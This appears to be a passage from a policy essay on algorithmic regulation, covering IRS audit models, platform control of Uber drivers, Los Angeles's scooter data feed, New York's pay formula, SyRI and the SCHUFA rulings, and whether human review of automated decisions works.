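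One likely reason is that the software checks claims against birth records, which are more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. According to TIGTA, the IRS has filled in many of the missing parental numbers, especially for mothers, but large gaps remain for fathers. Somebody has to decide how a blank field affects a family's score, and this seemingly minor data-cleaning decision can determine who gets an audit letter.

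The type of model also affects who gets audited. A classification model estimates how likely it is that a person has underpaid, whereas a regression model estimates by how much. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing $500 and another a 30% chance of owing $20,000. Classification ranks the first taxpayer higher, but regression ranks the second higher because the expected amounts are $400 and $6,000. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found that moving from classification, which the IRS had historically used, to regression shifted audits towards people with high incomes. A statistician could make that change without asking anyone outside the team. However, Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the type of model was responsible for the racial gap among EITC claimants.

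Older systems that use fixed rules are open to a different kind of error, in which programmers translate the rules into code incorrectly. The legal scholar Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how this happened with hundreds of rules in Colorado's benefits system. One error denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that the law did not contain. In effect the programmers had changed the law, without the authority to do so and probably without meaning to. Yeung (2023), in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration*, describes a similar failure in Arkansas, where software that assessed disabled people's need for care recorded a person with an amputated foot as having no foot problems.

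Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, anticipated this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Their examples were the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, where officials had first judged cases individually, then filled in forms on a screen, and finally left the decisions to software. The officials' discretion had moved to the people who turned the law into software, whose decisions applied to every case at once.

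Some power also moves upwards, to senior officials. Robodebt's programmers did not overrule the department's lawyers. Yeung's account fits this better than the idea that technicians are taking over. She argues that the designers of such systems aim for the result that best suits whoever commissions them. Governments present the projects as improvements to a process, with no grand political aim, and she thinks this "substantive emptiness" lets them pursue almost any political goal without defending it. Constant revision makes scrutiny harder still, because there may never be a final version to debate. Because her lecture argues from well-known failures, it is better at explaining how a government could hide its aims than at showing how often governments do.

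Buying software from a supplier can move these decisions out of government altogether. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies acquire machine-learning systems under purchasing rules, although the systems contain choices that would normally call for public deliberation. Suppose an agency buys a fraud detector that flags anyone scoring above 0.5, when a threshold of 0.7 would flag half as many people. The supplier's default setting is then a policy on how many innocent people to investigate. The agency may have no staff who would notice this. The supplier may also keep control of the data, which gives it further power.

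Lodge and Mennicken expect data analysts to gain influence relative to lawyers and economists, but they add in their LSE article that regulators will need to combine data analysis with other skills. Colorado's errors, for example, were mistakes of law, which a benefits lawyer could have caught by working through test cases with the programmers.

### When a stated goal is easier to control

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr make the best defence of algorithmic regulation on this point in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). A machine-learning system needs an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise, which people have to specify mathematically. Officials who write down their goal this precisely give the public and the courts something definite to examine. When a thousand officials use their own judgement, nobody can say exactly what they are collectively aiming for.

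The tax study supports this. Elzayn and colleagues could change the objective and see who would be audited, which would be impossible with a thousand examiners' hunches. The racial gap was smaller among people who did not claim the EITC, but examiners may have more say in choosing which of the higher earners to audit, and the researchers could not rule out that some examiners treated Black taxpayers differently. The IRS could also change its automated selection within months, much faster than it could retrain a whole workforce.

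But the defence works only if the system has an explicit objective that includes all of the agency's aims. Colorado's software and Robodebt applied fixed rules, so they had no formula from which anyone could read the goal. Boston's restaurant inspectors sometimes ignored the algorithm's list to serve aims the algorithm left out, and removing their discretion would have hidden those aims instead of clarifying them.

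Someone with the authority to change the objective must answer for it, and outsiders must be able to find out what it does. The IRS met the first requirement better than the second. It keeps its selection methods confidential so that people can't game them. The study was possible only because the IRS gave the researchers access to its data, and its estimates for 2014 came out in 2023. Even full publication of the methods would not satisfy the philosopher John Danaher, who worries about decisions whose reasoning people cannot follow.

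An agency can reveal a lot about its choice of goal without helping people cheat. The IRS could use its random audits to publish a yearly table like the one above, showing audit rates by race and income under several possible goals, along with the costs and the tax recovered. The table would not show which details on a return make an audit more likely. Members of Congress could then debate which goal the IRS should pursue without understanding the model.

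## Does it shift power to platforms?

In most of the systems described so far, a government chose what to measure and the consequences of a bad result. On a platform such as Uber, the company chooses both, and a city may have to ask it for data to find out what is happening. O'Reilly thought regulation by platforms could work better than ordinary regulation. It has given companies a great deal of power over the people who work through their apps, but cities have won some of their disputes with the companies.

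### Ratings in place of taxi rules

In 2013 O'Reilly argued in Beyond Transparency that taxi regulation did a poor job of ensuring good service or enough cabs. Uber and its rival Hailo asked every passenger to rate the driver and removed drivers who gave poor service. He thought this worked better than "any amount of government regulation". At Lyft and Sidecar, where people drove passengers in their own cars, he believed ratings had replaced regulation entirely, "seemingly with no ill effect".

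Ratings supply far more information than inspections. An inspector might see a cab once a year, while a busy driver may carry 100 passengers in a week. Ratings handle problems that passengers can see well, such as sandwich wrappers on the back seat. Morozov, in an essay that P2P Foundation quotes, used that example to mock the idea of replacing laws with ratings, asking why anyone would need a law against the wrappers when a one-star rating could punish the driver.

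A passenger can't see worn brakes, lapsed insurance or how long the driver has been awake. Her rating doesn't reflect the experience of the cyclist he nearly hit, just as guests' reviews on Airbnb, another of O'Reilly's examples, don't reflect that of the people who live next door. His chapter also describes a better arrangement, in which San Francisco and the review site Yelp worked on a standard for showing health inspectors' results beside customers' reviews. Diners can't check the kitchen themselves, so they need the inspectors' results as well as the reviews.

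An average rating can also be a harsh standard. If a platform removed drivers who fell below 4.6 out of 5, a driver with 90 five-star ratings and ten one-star ratings would be exactly at the limit. A driver whom every passenger gave four stars would lose his job. Prejudice could also lower a driver's average. If one passenger in 20 gave a driver one star because of his accent, and the rest gave him five, his average would be 4.8, halfway to dismissal. An official who refused someone a taxi licence because of his accent would be breaking the law, but the platform receives only the ratings, without the passengers' reasons.

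### The app as regulator

Ratings are a small part of how Uber controls its drivers. Its software covers all three parts of the framework that Eyert and colleagues applied to the company. It represents drivers by their location, their average rating and a score for how likely they are to be committing fraud. Court cases describe a "batched matching" system that pairs passengers with drivers and an "upfront pricing" system that calculates fares. If Uber concludes that a driver has broken its terms, it can close the driver's account.

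Taxi regulators also set fares and withdraw licences, but they usually publish the fare table, and it applies to every driver. Uber's drivers cannot look up the formula that decides which of them gets a trip. The Weizenbaum Institute's page *Control and coordination through algorithms* describes this kind of regulation as more dynamic than older forms of control, which for a driver can mean that the rules change without his knowing. Uber also earns money from the difference between what the passenger pays and what the driver gets, while a taxi commission doesn't keep a share of the fares it sets.

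### The risk team in Kraków

Some of these drivers went to court, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases against Uber and a smaller company, Ola. Uber had notified several drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, Uber had no personal contact with them and gave them no hearing. Uber argued that people, not software, had made the decisions, because the software only flagged possible fraud and a risk team in Kraków then investigated.

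The court rejected this because Uber had failed to show that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". It had seen no example in which the software blocked a driver and staff then talked to him before deciding whether to close his account. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated decisions, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation under European data-protection law.

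*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the explanation had to cover the factors Uber had considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that a partial explanation could protect those secrets, so they did not justify withholding an explanation entirely. The case was about information and did not settle whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

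Uber then sent two drivers more detail about the review in Kraków, which the court had already discounted, and nothing meaningful about the software. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union, describes the district court's ruling that October. The judge refused to cap the penalty of €4,000 a day and thought Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record, gives the same figures. The sum was large for two drivers, but €4,000 a day comes to about €1.5 million a year, which a company with yearly revenue in the tens of billions could pay for a long time.

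Metikoš points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. If Uber's staff in Kraków had done a real review, the drivers might have had no such right, even if the fraud score had largely determined the outcome.

### What Europe now requires of platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, closes that gap for platform workers. It covers software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write its requirements into national law:

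- Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while he is neither working nor offering to work.
- They must tell workers which systems monitor them, and what main factors the software uses to allocate work, set pay or restrict accounts.
- Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account.
- The worker must get written reasons for that decision. If he asks for a review, the platform has to answer within two weeks.
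- Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

The directive also tries to prevent symbolic review. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These rules would have given Uber's drivers a much stronger case. But a reviewer with five minutes per file and a high fraud score on the screen can still agree with the software every time, as Michigan's investigators often did. James Farrar, the union's general secretary, warned in 2023 that the proposed directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. Governments might start by checking how often reviewers overrule the software. If they almost never do so over thousands of cases, that would suggest that either the software is extraordinarily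 good or the review is symbolic.

Pay is harder to regulate in this way, because nobody expects a person to approve the price of every trip. The directive mostly relies on disclosure here, but WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers in seven countries, has asked a Dutch court to stop Uber from setting pay by software. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber unlawfully uses software alone to allocate trips and set drivers' pay. A preliminary report by the consultancy Oxera, which the foundation hired to estimate the losses, found that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337.

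These figures come from a claimant, and the court has not yet tested them. On the Dutch figure, just over half of the drivers did not lose out. Oxera's data came from drivers who had asked Uber for their records, and drivers who think they are losing money are probably more likely to ask. Even so, the drivers could make the claim only because the law let them obtain their own records. One driver with a year of trips can't tell whether the software has cut his pay or demand has fallen, but an economist with the records of many drivers might be able to.

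### A live feed from every scooter

Governments can also demand the data. Companies began renting out electric scooters in Los Angeles in 2017, and riders, who could leave them anywhere, soon cluttered the sidewalks with them. In 2018 the city began requiring the companies to get permits. Its Department of Transportation (LADOT) would grant a permit only to companies that supplied a live data feed, and it wrote a software standard for the feed, the Mobility Data Specification (MDS).

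LADOT's *MDS API Technical Compliance Overview* (2020) sets out what a company had to send:

1. a registration for each vehicle before it went onto the street;
2. a message with the time and place whenever the company put a vehicle out or took it away;
3. a similar message within five seconds of a rider unlocking or locking it;
4. the route within 24 hours of the ride, with a point at least every 30 metres.

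A two-kilometre ride therefore produced at least 67 points. The feed did not include the rider's name, phone number or bank card, according to the Open Mobility Foundation (2021), the non-profit that now maintains the standard.

Cities can also use MDS to send rules to companies in a form their software reads directly, such as a ban on scooters in a park or a limit of 10 miles an hour downtown. LADOT's *Technology Action Plan* (2019) described much broader uses, including digital parking signs that the city could reprogram from minute to minute. The plan said that MDS "does not set policy", since that was the job of elected leaders.

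Under LADOT's technical overview, scooters marked "unavailable" counted toward a company's limit, along with those being ridden or available to rent. A company with a limit of 3,500 and 300 broken scooters on the sidewalk could therefore offer only 3,200 for rent. The rule is sensible because it gives companies a reason to collect broken scooters, but it is a policy set out in a document for software engineers.

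### Uber objects to being watched

Uber, which owned the scooter company Jump, refused to send Los Angeles live data on individual trips. It argued that the collection was surveillance, and that with a little analysis anyone could work out where riders lived, worked or worshipped. City officials answered that they needed the data to enforce fleet limits and bans on riding in certain areas, and that the companies could not be trusted to police themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. suspends Uber's permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes* (2019), they also pointed out that Uber held far more personal information than the city did.

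Uber was not a neutral defender of privacy, as it had been collecting the same data and more. LAist reported that Uber also accused the city of "demanding free ownership" of its trip data, which is a commercial complaint. But Uber's motives don't make its argument wrong, and several privacy organisations agreed with it.

KTLA reported that Uber offered combined data in close to real time, instead of data on individual trips. Whether that would have been enough depends on the rule the city wanted to enforce.

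| What the city wants to enforce | Data it needs | What the data could reveal about a rider |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the number of scooters | A count of vehicles on the street | Nothing |
| Parking rules | Where each parked scooter is | Where somebody ended a ride |
| A ban on riding in a park | Routes, or a count of rides that entered the park | With routes, the whole journey |

Totals would be enough for some of these rules, but the company supplies them. If Uber reported 3,400 scooters and had 3,900 on the street, the city could not detect the error from the total alone. It would need the individual records or its own count.

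LADOT suspended Jump's permit in October 2019. The hearing officer, David Shapiro, upheld the suspension in February 2020 because Uber had broken the permit's conditions and had no evidence that anybody had used the data to identify a rider. He also criticised the city for not adequately explaining how the data would help to solve problems (Smart Cities Dive). Uber sued in March, about two weeks after telling the city that it would comply (SmartCitiesWorld, *Uber files lawsuit against LADOT over dockless data sharing*). It dropped the case in June because it had sold its scooter business to Lime (Bicycle Retailer, 2021), before any court had ruled on its objections.

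### A rider's lawsuit

Justin Sanchez, who rode scooters to work and to see friends, then sued the city with the help of civil liberties lawyers. He argued that the feed was an unreasonable search under the US Constitution. In his complaint, he gave the feed's precision as 1.11 centimetres. That is the length of one unit in the seventh decimal place of a degree of latitude, so the figure probably reflects how many decimal places the software used for coordinates. Ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to a few metres, though that is often enough to tell one house from the next.

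He also cited research in which two random points were enough to identify half of the people in a set of location data. The Open Mobility Foundation objected that such studies used other kinds of data. The scooter feed did not link one person's rides to each other, so nobody could build a rider's history from it directly. But a single ride can be revealing. ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* gives the example of a trip from somebody's home to a therapist's office. If only one person lives at the home address, the city can identify the rider without a name. Albert (2021), in *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*, reports that seven technologists, planners and privacy researchers told the appeals court that the lower court had been wrong to call the data anonymous.

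Sanchez lost in May 2022. The opinion by the federal judge Hurwitz (2022), in *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot*, relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally can't expect privacy in information they have voluntarily given to someone else. Riders know that the company has to track the scooter to charge for the trip, and they agree to this each time. The Supreme Court had made an exception for mobile phone location records, because people carry their phones everywhere and can hardly live without them. The judges thought neither was true of scooters. They concluded that the city had not carried out a search, so they did not have to decide whether one would have been reasonable.

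That reasoning gives regulators broad discretion. Most platforms need their customers' data to provide the service, so a government could apply the same reasoning to taxi rides, food deliveries or holiday lets. The rider in this case had even less say than Uber, which could negotiate with the city.

The main limits were therefore ones the city had set itself. LADOT's *Data Protection Principles* (2019) barred the police from the raw trip data unless the law required access, for example through a court order or subpoena. The Open Mobility Foundation adds that the police could get more data from the companies, and in 2021 it knew of no police force that had used MDS. This is somewhat reassuring, but a later city council could change the principles, and the city would still hold the records.

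### What the feed achieved

The feed let Los Angeles see much more of what the companies were doing than it could see of most businesses on its streets. The one-year trial covered eight companies and 10.3 million rides. *Dockless Bike/Scooter Share Pilot Program Update* (Reynolds, 2020), by LADOT's general manager, reported that the department had used MDS to check whether the companies were following the rules and whether the rules were working.

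Each company could run up to 10,500 vehicles if it put 7,500 of them in disadvantaged areas. The companies chose disadvantaged areas next to busy districts and sent no vehicles to others, especially in the San Fernando Valley. A company that ignored the offer gave up permits it may not have wanted.

The department's proposed replacement tied the duty to something the companies wanted, access to the popular beach district of Venice. Each company could have 3,500 vehicles, but if it put any in Venice, it would have to put 5% of its fleet in neighbourhoods with poor transport and high hardship. For a full fleet that is only 175 scooters, far fewer than the trial had asked for, but a company could not refuse without leaving Venice. The city could see from the data that its earlier incentive had failed, and it could use the permit to set a stronger one.

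### How Uber and Lyft changed New York's number

New York City uses the companies' records to regulate pay. Drivers earn money only while they have a passenger, so the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission built their waiting time into a minimum payment for each trip. When the rule took effect in February 2019, the formula, apart from a bonus for shared rides, was:

minimum pay in dollars = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilisation rate

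The first number covers the cost of running the car. The second comes to $17.22 an hour, the income after expenses that the city wanted drivers to have. The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' time on the app that they spend with passengers, and the commission set it at 58%. A 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles therefore paid at least $23.00 ($13.34 ÷ 0.58). At a rate of 50%, the same trip would pay at least $26.69.

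Dividing by the utilisation rate discourages the companies from filling the streets with idle drivers, since a lower rate makes every trip more expensive. But the rate includes only the time when a driver is on the app, and the companies decide who can log in. In 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out at quiet times.

Locking drivers out can reduce the minimum a company has to pay them. A driver who is out for ten hours and has passengers for five has a utilisation rate of 50%. If the company locks him out for two of the hours he would have spent waiting, his recorded time falls to eight hours and his rate rises to 62.5%. If the city recalculated the rate for everybody on that basis, the minimum for the example trip would fall from $26.69 to $21.35. The driver may have spent the same ten hours in his car and carried the same passengers, but he would earn about a fifth less.

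Uber blamed the pay rule for the lockouts. The companies were responding to an incentive the city had created, and taking on fewer drivers would have been a fair way to do so. Locking out people who had already driven into the city for a day's work is gaming, because it removes their waiting time from the city's count. In 2025 the commission raised the minimum by about 5% and required the companies to warn drivers before locking them out. A warning lets drivers plan their day, but it does not by itself stop lockouts from raising the rate. The city could do that by counting locked-out hours in the middle of a shift or by fixing the rate in advance.

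### Checking the company's figures

New York's records were probably accurate, but the companies could still change what the records showed. Los Angeles had to worry that a company would leave data out, so it sent people to check. A tester found a scooter on the street, compared its status in the feed with its status in the company's app, and rented it for more than six minutes. He then checked that records of the unlocking and locking had arrived and, a day later, that the route had too.

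This method could let a city collect much less data. In its plan, LADOT considered a "transportation tax" model, in which companies calculate what they owe from their own records and the city never sees live trips. LADOT objected that companies might underreport and that audits would cost money. But the audits could be small. If a company left out 10% of its trips at random and testers secretly took 30 rides, the chance that all 30 would appear in its records is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The city would need to see only the records of its testers' rides.

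The weak point of secret test rides is that the company may detect them. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show them a version of the app with cars that did not exist. A city that relies on test rides has to hide its testers' accounts from a company that is very good at spotting unusual customers. The city would also lose the live map of parked scooters, which it needs to get them off the sidewalk.

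A city needs a credible threat of punishment as well as data. Los Angeles could suspend Jump because seven other companies were renting out scooters and, as its spokeswoman said, all of them were following the rules. Suspending Uber or Lyft would be much harder for New York because the two companies carry most of the passengers who book rides by app. A suspension would leave many people waiting for a car and take work from the drivers whose pay the city was trying to protect.

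## Who answers for its decisions, and can they be contested?

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness, had reported unfavourably on her. The woman, known in court as OQ, asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. It would not say which facts had counted or how heavily, because it regarded those as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information. These facts come from *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023, more than five years after OQ first complained to a regulator.

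For somebody with a bad score, accountability involves four steps, and any of them can fail.

| What has to happen | How it fails |
|---|---|
| She learns that software scored her | Nobody has to tell her |
| Somebody gives her the reasons | Each organisation has only part of the answer, keeps it secret, or cannot follow the model itself |
| An independent body judges the reasons | It sees too little to check them |
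| Consequences follow | They fall on a junior employee, or on nobody |

Political theorists call difficulties like OQ's the problem of many hands. SCHUFA, which knew the reasons, said it had not made the decision. The lender had made it, but scoring companies don't usually share their reasons with clients, so the lender would not have known them.

Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief calling it a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective had done poor work, but the chief had himself said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and nobody seems to have punished the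 people who chose to give it to detectives.

### A risk model the judges could not see

The Dutch government's SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) failed at the first three steps. It looked for people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Town councils, the tax office and other agencies could pool their records, which covered 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing. The software gave a person points for each risk indicator that applied. If the total passed a cut-off, staff at an inspectorate checked the case and could file a risk report. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

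The government announced each project in its official gazette, but no law required it to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. People could check the register only if they thought to ask. Anyone the system had flagged would probably not have known, so it is unsurprising that civil-liberties groups, a trade union and two writers brought the court case.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains why the judges ruled against the government. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that authorities may use risk profiles to find it, but they had to decide whether the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and people's right to a private life under Article 8 of the convention. The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges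 could not check this because the state would not disclose the indicators or the model, in case people changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it.

The little that the state revealed was not reassuring. An indicator earned more points the less likely it was to occur. Suppose that 1% of honest households and 1% of fraudulent ones use almost no water. Low water use would earn a lot of points because it is rare, but it would be worthless as evidence of fraud. An indicator's value as evidence depends on how much more common it is among fraudulent households than among honest ones. The state said that the inspectorate had validated its indicators, which may have dealt with this problem, but the court saw no proof.

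The judges were also concerned about bias, because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants, supported by the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued that searching such districts uncovers more irregularities there than elsewhere and so confirms their bad reputation. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, but it held that nobody could rule this out while the model was secret, and that the inspectorate's own checks for false hits did not make up for the secrecy. No independent body reviewed projects beforehand. Each agency decided whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised on projects consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

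The state had a real reason for secrecy, since people can game a score they understand. But the court objected that no safeguard compensated for the secrecy. It might have accepted a law that let an independent inspector examine the model in confidence and required the government to notify people it had flagged.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Hague judges did not decide whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They said only that such a report significantly affected the person it concerned, even if no investigation followed. The CJEU had to answer a similar question about OQ's credit score.

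The GDPR prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA in effect argued that none of this applied to it, because a lender made the final decision.

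The CJEU rejected this, holding that calculating a score is an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. Without this rule, the judges reasoned, people like OQ would have a gap in their legal protection. Companies like SCHUFA therefore need one of the three exceptions and owe people an explanation. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

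It is unclear how strongly a client must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the ruling plainly applies, but if it refuses 60, it is much harder to say. Even a very high refusal rate doesn't quite prove reliance, because staff might have refused the same people without seeing the scores. A regulator could check by having staff decide some applications without the score.

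The same reasoning might apply to government. If officials almost always stop a benefit when a fraud score is high, then calculating the score is arguably the decision. This reasoning might also have helped Uber's drivers, whose right to an explanation depended on a court's finding that the company's human review was symbolic. But the CJEU ruled on a case with a scoring company and a separate lender, and it stressed that the gap in legal protection arose because three parties were involved. When one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it, a court could still ask only whether its staff really reviewed the decision.

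### What the explanation has to contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, another scoring company, assessed her automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so knowing it did not help her understand the refusal.

The CJEU ruled on her case in February 2025. According to its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could make sense of it. The judges suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result.

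Suppose a company gives each customer 40 points, adds 5 for each year at the same address, subtracts 10 for each late bill, and requires 60 to pass. Its records show a customer with two years at her address and one late bill, so she scores 40. The company could tell her that she would have passed with six years at the address. If she has lived there for six years, she knows which record to correct without having seen the formula.

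This also works for models too complex for anyone to follow, because the company can change one input and run the model again. It is less useful when a model has hundreds of inputs, because the company could choose which changes to mention and might pick the least embarrassing. Such an explanation also doesn't help a person argue that years at an address shouldn't count at all.

The CJEU also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to show it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a sensible answer to refusals like SCHUFA's, and the Dutch government could have made a similar arrangement for SyRI. The main weakness of this approach is that somebody has to bring a case, and few people would go to court over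 a €10 phone contract.

### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Court cases come after the harm, whereas governments have mostly tried to prevent it by requiring a person to oversee the software. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require the human's part to be "meaningful", which generally means that the official can overrule the software, understands it, and considers everything relevant to the case.

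The evidence Green collected suggests that none of these conditions is a reliable safeguard:

- London police officers who could reject the matches suggested by a facial recognition system judged them to be correct three times as often as they really were.
- American judges can overrule scores that predict whether a defendant is dangerous, and they often do, but mostly to detain people whom the score would release. They were often harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same score.
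- Explanations of how a model reached its answer sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.
- Training reduced automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but did not eliminate it.

Part of the reason is that agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making the predictions.

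Green cites more encouraging evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a study found that child-protection staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. A judge who departs from a score may also be considering something it leaves out, as Boston's restaurant inspectors sometimes did. But it is hard to excuse the racial pattern that way.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, tested for automation bias in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of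 poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The researchers call this selective adherence, which means that a reviewer can clear some people of a false accusation while letting similar accusations against others stand. They repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare-benefit scandal and did not find selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade. The cases were also hypothetical, so the officials did not face the backlog that makes it tempting to accept the algorithm's output.

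The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias occurs with newer AI tools, for instance in medical diagnosis, but that its size seems to depend on the task, the screen design and how accountable users are for the result. The Dutch results are compatible with this. An agency therefore has to test whether its reviewers are useful.

How often human reviewers overrule the software is a poor test of their work on its own. Suppose the software gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer overrules 50 at random. His overrule rate matches the software's error rate, but on average he corrects two or three mistakes and adds 47 or 48, raising the total from 50 to about 95. A rate close to zero is still a warning, but a higher rate doesn't prove that the review is any good. A better test is to slip files with known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many they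 catch. Some experiments have found that people use algorithms better if they make a provisional decision before seeing the advice, though this takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

Courts sometimes approve a tool they distrust because a person makes the final decision. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld a man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, though it might usefully prompt a judge to look at the file again. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, testing it would have been better than trusting judges to ignore its mistakes.

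Green proposes that before using a system, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval. The history of SyRI suggests that approval alone is a weak check. The Dutch parliament amended a statute to authorise SyRI. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, warned that it was hard to think of personal data the system could not use, but the government went ahead, and the model stayed secret. Green's proposal would help mainly because agencies would have to publish their evidence.

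### Audits and registers

Auditors can check a system without waiting for a victim to complain, and can see material that the state kept from the judges in The Hague. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends money and carries out policy, tested nine government algorithms against a set of basic requirements. Only three met them all, and the other six had problems ranging from poor control over the algorithm's performance to bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

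Nine algorithms were a small sample. When the auditors surveyed the government's use of AI in 2024, agencies reported 433 systems. The agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half, and had entered only about 5%, or roughly 20, in the government's public register of algorithms. A citizen who searched the register and found nothing would therefore have learned very little about whether an agency was using AI.

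Even a complete register would only partly solve the problem that people do not know they have been scored. A resident of Rotterdam could learn from it that a fraud model exists, but not that the model gave her a high score last March. The agency would have to write to her about the score. It could do so after an investigation ends, so that the notice does not give a real fraudster time to hide the evidence.

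The auditors can publish findings and make recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to switch a system off. Their work therefore matters most when a minister, parliament or court acts on it.

### What the statutes require

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, covers evidence from automatic equipment such as traffic cameras. The authority must have the equipment legally and technically reviewed, mark it clearly and publish its location. Officials must check what it records before using it to support a penalty. They must also promptly tell the accused person and make it easy to look up the record and respond.

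These rules are strong on paper, and they require the authority to check before it imposes a penalty. But they work better for checking measurements than for checking inferences. An official who checked the tax records used in Robodebt would have found them accurate. The error was in assuming that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Britain's version of the GDPR generally banned organisations from letting software alone make significant decisions about people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most such decisions if the organisation tells the person, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

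Under the old rules an organisation had to fit its system into an exception before using it, whereas protection now depends much more on people objecting afterwards. Green notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a human review, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they get one. In Michigan few people appealed against the automated fraud findings, although most of the findings were wrong. Little will go wrong if British authorities use the new freedom for parking permits, but using it to stop benefits would be much riskier.

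The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for public bodies that use "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for granting, reducing or reclaiming essential benefits. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system, enter it in an EU register, assign trained people to oversee it, and tell the people concerned that they are using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask what part the AI played in it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

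The notice and the register address the failures that made SyRI hard to challenge. But the act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's averaging. A simple formula can do as much damage as a complicated model, so a law that aims to protect people from automated decisions should apply to both, as the GDPR does.

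### Does code leave room for argument?

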